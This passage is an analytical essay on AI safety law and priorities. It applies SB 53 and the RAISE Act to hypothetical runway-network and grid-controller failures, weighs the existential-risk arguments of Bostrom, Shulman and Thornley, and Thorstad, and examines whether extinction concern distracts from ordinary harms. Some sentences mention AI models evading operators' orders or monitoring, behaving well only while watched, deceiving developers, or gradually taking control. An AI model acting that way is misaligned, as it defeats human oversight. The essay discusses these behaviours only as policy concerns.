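Both accidents pass the American threshold of 50 people, but they fail the other tests. The runway network produces only one kind of output, so it is not a general-purpose model. It is also far too small. Suppose it needs 10 billion operations to process an image, and engineers train it on 10 million images, going through the whole set 100 times. Training takes roughly three times as much computing as processing alone, so the total is:

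10¹⁰ × 10⁷ × 100 × 3 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold for a frontier model is about three million times higher.

Even if the network were enormous, the crash would be excluded because the network neither helped anyone build a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. A person who made the same mistake might be charged with manslaughter, but the American laws list murder and assault, not manslaughter. The same reasoning excludes the grid controller, which did the job its operators gave it, but badly.

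The single-incident requirement excludes other serious failures. If a fault in a widely used driving program killed one person in each of 200 separate crashes, more people would die than in the airliner, but no single crash would come near the threshold.

### Is there a gap?

SB 53 sensibly leaves the airliner crash to aviation authorities, who can already demand evidence, refuse approval and ground the fleet. If California extended the law to runway networks, the manufacturer would have to publish a safety framework and report the crash. New York's legislators also wrote that the RAISE Act's duties add to those in other laws, so a developer cannot use the act to escape ordinary safety rules.

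SB 53's drafters also kept it narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier. A company that makes runway networks may have 40 employees and no realistic way to cause a disaster on the scale that worries the legislators. It should have to prove that its product works, but requiring it to assess whether the network could help with biological weapons would waste its time.

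The argument for a division of labour is weaker for the grid controller, because the other half of the work may not be done. Reliability rules can require a utility to maintain the power supply without requiring anyone to examine the data used to train a controller. The EU's high-risk rules would do more, but they have not taken effect, and they will exclude many existing systems and all undesignated operators. For now, a controller could go into service without any outside check on how it was trained to recognise an overload.

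The remedy is to strengthen the law on dangerous uses. Even if SB 53's threshold were lowered from 50 deaths to one, it would still not cover a small controller that causes a death by accident. Requiring tests of learned controllers before they can disconnect customers would address the danger directly, regardless of the model's size or how many people a failure might kill. Legislators could make that change without weakening the laws on catastrophic risk.

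### General-purpose models in plant and traffic software

The division is harder to maintain when a company puts a general-purpose model inside equipment that a sector regulator oversees. Suppose the utility replaces its controller with a licensed frontier model that can open circuit breakers. The model misreads a maintenance message and disconnects the region, and 60 people die.

The model and the death toll are now large enough for SB 53, but an accidental error by the model is not one of the listed causes, even though the law's opening findings express concern about catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses. If the operators had ordered the model to stop and it had found a way around the order, the blackout would count as the result of a model evading their control. Without such an order, it probably would not.

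The developer might still have to report the blackout. SB 53 counts "loss of control" that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident but does not define the phrase. A regulator could apply it to a model that acted too fast for the operators to stop, while the developer could argue that the model was following its instructions. The utility would have no reporting duty, because SB 53 places that duty on companies that train frontier models, not on their customers.

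In Europe, the model's developer would have to consider foreseeable uses when assessing systemic risk. If the controller were high-risk, its provider would also need a written agreement with the developer about information and technical access. The developer of a general-purpose model could not avoid this by releasing it under an open-source licence. When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share known failure modes and give access for tests if asked, unless it clearly ruled out such a conversion beforehand. A utility that converted the system anyway would have to prove its controller safe without help from the original provider, which knows the system best.

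Supervision would also be split. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and, in most cases, the systems that a model's developer builds on them. The Omnibus makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and regulated products, so a national authority would supervise the grid controller even if the model's developer had built it. This makes sense because national authorities are more likely to understand the local grid, but an investigation of the blackout would need evidence from both the national authority and the AI Office. Under the code, signatories have two days to report serious incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

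A shared model could also turn many narrow failures into one very large one, because a faulty update would reach every copy, as it did with Cruise's cars. If 30 utilities used the same frontier model, they could all black out on the same night, and no neighbouring region could help. A regulator who checked each utility separately could miss this danger. The risk of simultaneous failures is a much better reason than the air crash for adding malfunctions in critical infrastructure to the American list of causes.

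General-purpose models may also enter these systems through less visible jobs. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies a real-time translation tool as high-risk when control-centre staff and drivers need it to communicate with each other. A frontier model would be an obvious choice for that work. If it translated "stop before the bridge" as "stop after the bridge" and a bus drove into a river as a result, the European high-risk rules could apply to the tool once they take effect. But the accident would not be a catastrophic risk under either American law, even if more than 50 passengers drowned.

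## The argument that only existential risk matters

The American laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at about 50 deaths. On the existential-only view, that threshold is far too low, because only threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential matter. The best argument for this view is a calculation of how much would be lost if humanity died out.

### How many lives are at stake

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that if people could eventually settle it, with 10 billion living around each star, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that the chance of ever settling it matters much more than the date, because human choices might delay settlement by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years.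 By this reasoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom's remark about the first four priorities of standard utilitarians comes from this paper.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without any space travel. Suppose that Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about 100 years:

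10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose somebody reduces the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

By Bostrom's arithmetic, that tiny reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Certifying the hypothetical fleet of 5,000 airliners saved about 223 lives a year. By the same arithmetic, reducing extinction risk by about two in 100 trillion would do as much good as a year of certification.

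The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they would have existed anyway. Bostrom supports it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them.

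Bostrom also responds to people who think extinction is too unlikely to matter. He argues that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the method behind it. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk is about one in 100,000.

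### Counting only people alive now

Many people do not regard the absence of future generations as a loss on this scale. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent for a decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population below 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one this decade is about 1 percent. For an American, that is roughly ten times the risk of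 dying in a car accident.

Ord's figure for AI alone also works out at about 1 percent a decade. A 1 percent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people now alive would mean 80 million expected deaths. Airline crashes kill hundreds of people a year, or several thousand in a decade. Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative, and Ord's figure includes outcomes that some people would survive. But even if 1 percent is a thousand times too high, the expected toll would still be 80,000 deaths.

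Shulman and Thornley also estimate costs, because a large expected toll may not be reducible at a reasonable price. The measures they propose against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including perhaps $10 billion for research and policy on AI. They assume that the whole package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting steeply for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

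On these cautious figures, preventing catastrophes costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, whereas certifying the hypothetical fleet costs about $670,000. With the 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the cost of preventing catastrophes falls to $440,000 per American life. If lives everywhere are counted, even the cautious version saves 5 million people at $80,000 each. Preventing catastrophes probably saves more lives per dollar, but how many more depends on ordinary estimates of cost and effect.

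This argument also gives extinction no special status. If only living people count, killing all 8 billion is 1.6 times as bad as killing 5 billion, whether or not the survivors rebuild. Anyone who treats existential risk as a separate category has to count future generations too.

### Why a low ranking does not stop inspections

Bostrom's arithmetic ranks uses of the next unit of effort. If the estimates are sound, a philanthropist with a spare million dollars and no commitments should probably spend it on existential risk before runway cameras. But the method adds up lives, so the 150 passengers in the hypothetical crash count as 150. The existential-only view requires their deaths to count for nothing, which the method cannot show, and the method has no bearing on whether the crash was a safety problem.

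Ranking existential risk above other risks does not give an aviation regulator a reason to stop inspecting. Closing the inspection office would cause crashes without making extinction any less likely. The manufacturer pays for most of the evidence in a certification programme, and would not donate the savings to research on extinction if the programme ended. The inspectors know about flight controls and maintenance records, and few of them could switch to studying how a superintelligent system might deceive its developers.

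Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate that insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, which makes them nearly 170 times as cost-effective as certifying the hypothetical fleet. If a low ranking were a reason to abandon a safety programme, the comparison with bednets would already have been a reason to abandon aircraft certification and most fire brigades in rich countries.

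### Who holds the pure view

Bostrom calls the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe "at best" a rule of thumb, and says there are clearly other moral ends. The rule is for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, who should not waste their limited altruism. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If those people are unlikely to live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, and concluded that preventing it should be a very important but not completely dominating concern.

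Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They limit this claim to the decisions they consider most important, which are how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career to choose. Their claims are comparative, and they deny that near-future benefits are small in absolute terms. They think it possible, "but far from obvious", that the far future also matters most in policy decisions within a narrow area. An aviation authority deciding how to test runway networks faces such a decision.

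Other prominent statements are also weaker than the view that only existential risk matters. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that humanity's first priority should be to survive, which allows for other priorities. Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to establish existential safety as an overriding ethical priority.

Some people who care most about the far future reject an exclusive focus on existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would remove a 1 percent chance of extinction this century but make civilisation 5 percent less valuable for ever. Without the government, the future has 99 percent of its potential expected value, and with it only 95 percent. Someone who looked only at existential risk would choose the government, which the paper counts as a mistake.

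Bostrom came closest to the existential-only view in 2003, when he concluded that standard utilitarians should focus all their efforts on existential risk, but this conclusion only ranks priorities. The existential-only view is more useful as an extreme case for testing arguments than as a description of what any of these writers think.

### Doubts about the numbers

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that people today can affect the risk of extinction mainly in this century and perhaps a few after it. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times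 higher.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Keep Bostrom's population, so that every century adds a billion lives, and let r be the chance of extinction in each later century. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected number of lives, including this century's, is 10⁹/r. The last column gives the value of reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸:

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved |
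|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5 billion | 50 |
| 1 percent | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |

The same effort saves 50 lives or 100 million, depending on dangers that nobody alive today will face. Pessimism about those dangers weakens the argument, because rescuing humanity from one disaster is worth less if another will soon follow. Thorstad makes the same point about a proposed $250 billion programme against biological disasters. In the most favourable of its three published models, the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for good global health charities.

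The numbers are large again if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be very safe. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone once people had self-sustaining colonies elsewhere, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and people with access to superintelligent advice could foresee more of the remaining dangers. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds the arguments for this hypothesis that don't appeal to AI too weak. Among the arguments that do, Critch and Krueger suggest that safe and powerful AI could automate measures against other catastrophes. Someone who expects this can consistently believe that AI is the greatest danger now and that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it develops AI safely.

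Thorstad's objections barely weaken the argument based on people alive now, because that argument does not depend on later centuries. The objections are a good reason to distrust claims that work on existential risk is millions of times more valuable than anything else, but they do not justify neglecting a 1 percent chance of 8 billion deaths.

### Small chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. Most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand. If they are right, calculating expected lives saved cannot settle every choice between an ordinary benefit and a remote chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill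 regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and Bostrom mentions extremely small chances as an unresolved problem.

One answer is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In a long series of gambles, the first could offer a modest benefit for certain, and each later one a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger prize, until the last offers a tiny chance of something enormous. Someone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must, at some point in the series, refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes.

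Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances available to a whole society are not so small. They think it reasonable to estimate at least a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of careful spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. That is higher than the risk of death on a 35-mile bicycle ride, about one in a million, for which cyclists wear helmets. The case is less clear for one person who gives $10,000, which in one of their examples has a one-in-10-billion chance of changing the outcome.

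Aviation regulators also act on tiny probabilities, limiting each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. But a large fleet flies millions of hours a year, so a lower failure rate eventually means fewer crashes. Extinction can happen only once, so people who work to prevent it have no accident record with which to correct a bad estimate, and most will never find out whether they made any difference.

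### Views that do not add up lives

Some moral philosophers deny that small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to one. On a strict version of their view, we should compare people's claims individually and help whoever has the strongest. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* argues that such views conflict deeply with strong longtermism, and that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to accommodate them.

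Greaves and MacAskill reply that these views can excuse people from too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular stranger, as can someone deciding whether to vote or reduce their carbon emissions. Yet people ought to act in at least some of these cases, apparently because so much is at stake overall. They concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which may be an important difference.

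Comparing people individually may not favour aviation anyway. Certification would lower the risk of death for a passenger who flies 20 hours a year with the hypothetical fleet by about 20 in a million over ten years. A 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk lowers each living person's risk by only one in 100 million, so the passenger has the stronger claim. But Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's risk by more than 500 in a million over the decade. If their estimates are right, someone who refuses to add up lives has a reason to ignore Bostrom's trillions of future people, but not the danger to people alive now.

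### Duties that come with a job

Suppose an aviation inspector approves a landing system without reading the file, to spend the afternoon studying human extinction. The inspector wrongs the passengers even if the research has a higher expected value. The passengers board partly because someone has the job of checking the aircraft, and nobody else will check it if the inspector doesn't. Thorstad lists a similar objection to longtermism, that pressing duties people already have, such as repairing past wrongs, may take precedence over promoting the welfare of people in the far future.

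Greaves and MacAskill would answer that ordinary permissions and duties can give way when the stakes are high enough. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. But they accept that some prohibitions may hold whatever the stakes, and apply their argument to choices that involve no serious wrong. In their example, a graduate who becomes an AI safety researcher instead of a development economist breaks no promise to anyone.

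The inspector's duty is therefore a good reason to read the file, but it does not determine which career a graduate should choose or how many inspectors a legislature should employ. Shulman and Thornley think legislatures should not use Bostrom's arithmetic to settle such questions either. It would justify very high taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would vote out a government that tried this.

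Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and also spend as much on the far future as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild civilisation. Under this proposal, the government would also fund an aviation certification programme that passed the cost-benefit test.

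### Narrow safety work as practice

Some people argue that work on ordinary failures also reduces existential risk, so there is no need to choose between them. Critch and Krueger see this overlap as an advantage, because many principles of existential safety have concrete counterparts in present systems that researchers can study. Some methods will not carry over to much more capable AI, so Critch and Krueger treat finding out which ones will as a research subject in itself.

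This is a sensible way to choose research projects. A method that lets a network detect when an image is unlike its training data might help with much more capable systems. A stored map of runway locations almost certainly won't, though it might prevent more crashes. If both were valuable only as practice for existential safety, a funder would have to prefer the method to the map even for landing aircraft.

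The argument from practice therefore depends on the existential premise, because it gives a reason to care about runway networks only if extinction from AI is a real danger and the lessons will carry over. If either assumption were false, that reason would disappear, but the passengers would still be in the same danger. Anyone who already cares about the passengers has enough reason to care about the networks and can treat lessons about extinction as an extra benefit.

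### Many small failures as a path to catastrophe

Discussions of existential risk usually concern a "decisive" event, in which very advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. For example, faulty grid controllers might cause repeated blackouts until hospitals ran down their reserves and people stopped trusting official warnings. A later pandemic could then do much more damage than it otherwise would have.

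If narrow failures can help push society towards an irreversible collapse, somebody who cares only about existential risk has a reason to care about the ones that do. The hypothetical air crash probably wouldn't, because investigators would find the cause, the airline would ground its aircraft, and society would carry on. Anyone defending aircraft certification on this basis would have to prove a long and disputed chain of effects before the 150 deaths could count.

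There are also good reasons to doubt that accumulated breakdowns would end humanity. Extinction requires everyone to die, and some isolated communities hardly depend on modern technology and would survive its failure. Companies introduce AI systems at different times and for different purposes, so the systems would tend to fail separately, and people could correct or ban the worst of them before the others failed. Even a collapse of civilisation would be existential only if it were permanent, and Bostrom points out that one would need to explain why the survivors never rebuilt.

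Failures may not stay separate when utilities share software, since one faulty update could disable many of them on the same night. That could kill a great many people, but the survivors could still restore the power. A more convincing path to extinction is that people gradually hand over so much of the economy, the media and the armed forces to AI that they can no longer stop it from making the world uninhabitable for them. The AI systems in that scenario would be capable and keep working, unlike a camera system that gets the position of a wet runway wrong.

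## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from ordinary failures

Ranking extinction first could lead people to neglect aircraft inspections if voters, donors and legislators have limited attention, even though the ranking doesn't require it. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Complaints like this combine three claims: that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, that it takes money and legislative time away from them, and that people use it to weaken existing safety standards. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

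### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table gives the effect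 of reading the existential headlines:

| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
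| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P values are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, mostly by amounts that chance could explain. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, a drop that only just missed significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement. The June result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop as large as May's is unlikely.

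In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the threat to their own lives. Such warnings are therefore unlikely to distract many people from ordinary failures.

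The experiments do not settle the question. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and a respondent can rate every danger highly, whereas a legislator who spends a month on one bill has less time for others. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi mention are bias, misinformation and job losses, not crashes or blackouts. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats their result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich announcement that the debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

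### Money and legislative time

Most AI bills in American state legislatures have been about subjects other than extinction. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. About 3 percent were mainly about frontier or foundation models and 5 percent about "AI safety". Even if all of these were about extinction, which is unlikely, they would make up about 8 percent of the total. High-risk automated decisions, employment and health care together accounted for 30 percent. In the same year, Montana passed a law that requires risk management policies for AI in critical infrastructure, although operators can comply with an existing plan prepared under federal rules.

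The pattern continued in 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, fourteen of them on companion chatbots. Only Illinois was close to passing a new law on frontier models. It has since become the third state with one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

Counting bills is a crude way to measure attention. One fight over a frontier-model law may take up more of a committee's time than ten chatbot bills, and nobody knows what the legislators would otherwise have done. But setbacks to laws on ordinary uses have explanations other than concern about extinction. Babwah Brennen describes the near collapse of broad state laws against algorithmic discrimination, and Gluck and colleagues attribute much of the opposition to such laws to industry and free-market groups. In Europe, legislators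 blamed late technical standards when they postponed the high-risk rules.

Money for work on existential risk is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors from mid-2026, reports that the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is more than doubling its grants this year. Longview Philanthropy's total for reducing AI risk since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. Most of the big donors have been in the field for years, and the bulletin finds little money from newcomers. If these donors gave less to AI safety, they would probably give more to pandemic preparedness or global health, not to runway testing or aircraft certification.

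There seems to be no comparable total for work on ordinary AI failures, and it would be hard to compile because manufacturers pay for much of that work from their own engineering budgets. Without a total, nobody can say whether the work has shrunk. Extinction research may also compete for people more than for money, since an engineer who could have tested braking software may take a job studying deceptive models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that presenting the field as being about extinction will also put off researchers with other safety concerns. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship to measure how far apart safety and ethics researchers work, but such separation doesn't show that either group takes resources from the other.

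Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that there is little support for the claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. They examine possible mechanisms, such as talk of extinction helping technology executives dominate policy debates, and find that the executives' existing wealth and power better explain their prominence. They also cite evidence that funding for AI ethics groups continued as concern about extinction rose. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the paper acknowledges some real trade-offs. Removing biased text from training data, for example, may seem urgent to people focused on present harms and nearly useless to those focused on extinction.

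So the evidence that concern about extinction has drained money or legislative time is thin, and so is the evidence that it hasn't.

### Weaker safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West make the more serious accusation that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations are using an arms race with China and speculation about existential risk to replace established safety limits with weaker ones, first in the armed forces and then, probably, in civilian life.

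Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI companies' practices with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the numerical analysis of risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a "safety case" to help set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets one. Companies also promise, without giving a number, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe".

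Their military evidence is more concrete. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to determine how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defence. The task force tested what the models could do in general, not whether they were safe for a particular task, and was succeeded by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" that has published little about its test methods. The US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. In Gaza, Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, a language in which the models are known to be less accurate, and used the results to help choose targets. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile-phone data, which misses people whose phones are off and children without phones.

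These examples are good evidence that armed forces have used AI with too little testing. They don't show anyone formally raising a limit on risk, and the spread of low standards to civilian systems is a prediction. Khlaaf and Myers West reason that civilian and military standard-setters borrow from each other, so low military standards "may" become a precedent for energy or policing.

It is also doubtful that fear of extinction causes the neglect of ordinary failures. A defender of existential-risk work would say that someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to oppose rushing it into weapons. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for one of the main existential-risk funds, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. The defender could add that tests of dangerous capabilities cover risks that ordinary hazard analysis does not, such as whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen,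 and were never a substitute for checking a targeting system.

That reply works less well against people who fear powerful AI and therefore want their own country to have it first. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a January 2025 article on keeping America's AI advantage, co-written by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. For people who reason this way, a greater danger is a reason to hurry, and testing takes time. But the hurry comes from the premise that there is a race. A government that had never considered extinction risk could skip the same tests because it feared losing an ordinary war.

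A civilian example suggests the same thing. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes pressure on two foundations of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that half the dose carries half the added cancer risk and that no dose is entirely safe. The duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable follows naturally from this model, because every avoided dose prevents some harm. AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, the executive orders that shortened licensing deadlines also directed the regulator to consult the defence and energy departments on exposure limits.

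Here AI is putting a civilian safety standard under pressure, but the reasons Guerra and Khlaaf report are demand for electricity and competition with other countries, not the survival of humanity. Anyone who wants to protect reactor standards would do better to challenge those reasons than to argue about superintelligence.

### The complaint in reverse

People who worry about extinction can make the opposite complaint, that attention to ordinary failures crowds out preparation for much worse ones. *Big bang, low bar* responds to the *Nature* editorial in a similar way, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. On this view, it cannot be dismissed just because present harms are more certain.

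In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. The concern about smaller models was reasonable, since a runway network is a small, specialised model. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also leaves them out, so his objection did not lead to a law that deals with ordinary failures.

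A subtler form of crowding out comes from the belief that ordinary precautions are enough. On this view, society needn't study scenarios in which AI takes control, because AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, malice or poor judgement, which society already has good reasons to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to study such scenarios to learn which human weaknesses matter in them. An airline that trains its pilots to watch the runway guidance has prepared for a network that makes mistakes, but not for a system that behaves well only while somebody is watching.

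This reverse complaint is no better supported than the original. Few bills address frontier models, but three states have passed laws on them, and a danger that comes from a handful of companies may not need many laws.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps stop trying to settle which danger matters more and look for policies that both want. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people who cannot agree on a principle still agree on a rule. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without sharing a theory of where rights come from. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute will not end soon but action is needed now.

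Stix and Maas also draw a warning from nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading scientists in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to a choice between two caricatures. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The areas Stix and Maas suggest for similar agreement on AI include military uses and disinformation, but agreeing on concrete goals applies just as well to machinery.

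Incident reporting is the easiest way to serve both concerns. A road-safety regulator wants to know that a car misjudged an articulated bus, because every other car with that software may do the same. Someone worried about extinction wants to know that a model got around its monitoring, even if no one was hurt, because a more capable model might do so with worse results. Both need to know the software version, what the system did, what its operators expected and who noticed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives people worried about extinction another reason to care about ordinary incident reports, since present harms may leave society less able to cope with other threats.

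People concerned about extinction and people concerned about ordinary failures can also both support independent testing. Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of frontier models, and an aviation authority could ask an independent laboratory to test a runway-detection network on images its developer has never seen. The two kinds of tests would have little in common, so the groups could agree on the need for independent testing and still compete for funding and testers.

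People who disagree about AI's future have already reached such agreements. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. All five support independent audits, better reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

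That last point shows how an agreement of this kind can break down, a limit Stix and Maas acknowledge. If engineers could show that a small landing network met the airliner limit, an aviation authority would have good reason to let it land aircraft unsupervised. The forecasters might accept that too, but they would want much more evidence before letting a very capable general-purpose model run a power grid, however few blackouts it had caused. Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement can put off a debate people need to have, or be too vague to use. Everybody can sign up to "responsible AI development" because it commits them to nothing specific, unlike a certification scheme with named tests.

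The camps disagree about Tallinn's speed limits on training larger models. Slowing training makes sense to someone who thinks the next model might escape control, and it could be worth a great deal of lost progress. The reasons for certifying a runway camera don't support such limits. Someone who cares only about crashes might even oppose them if a larger model would help engineers find the camera's faults.
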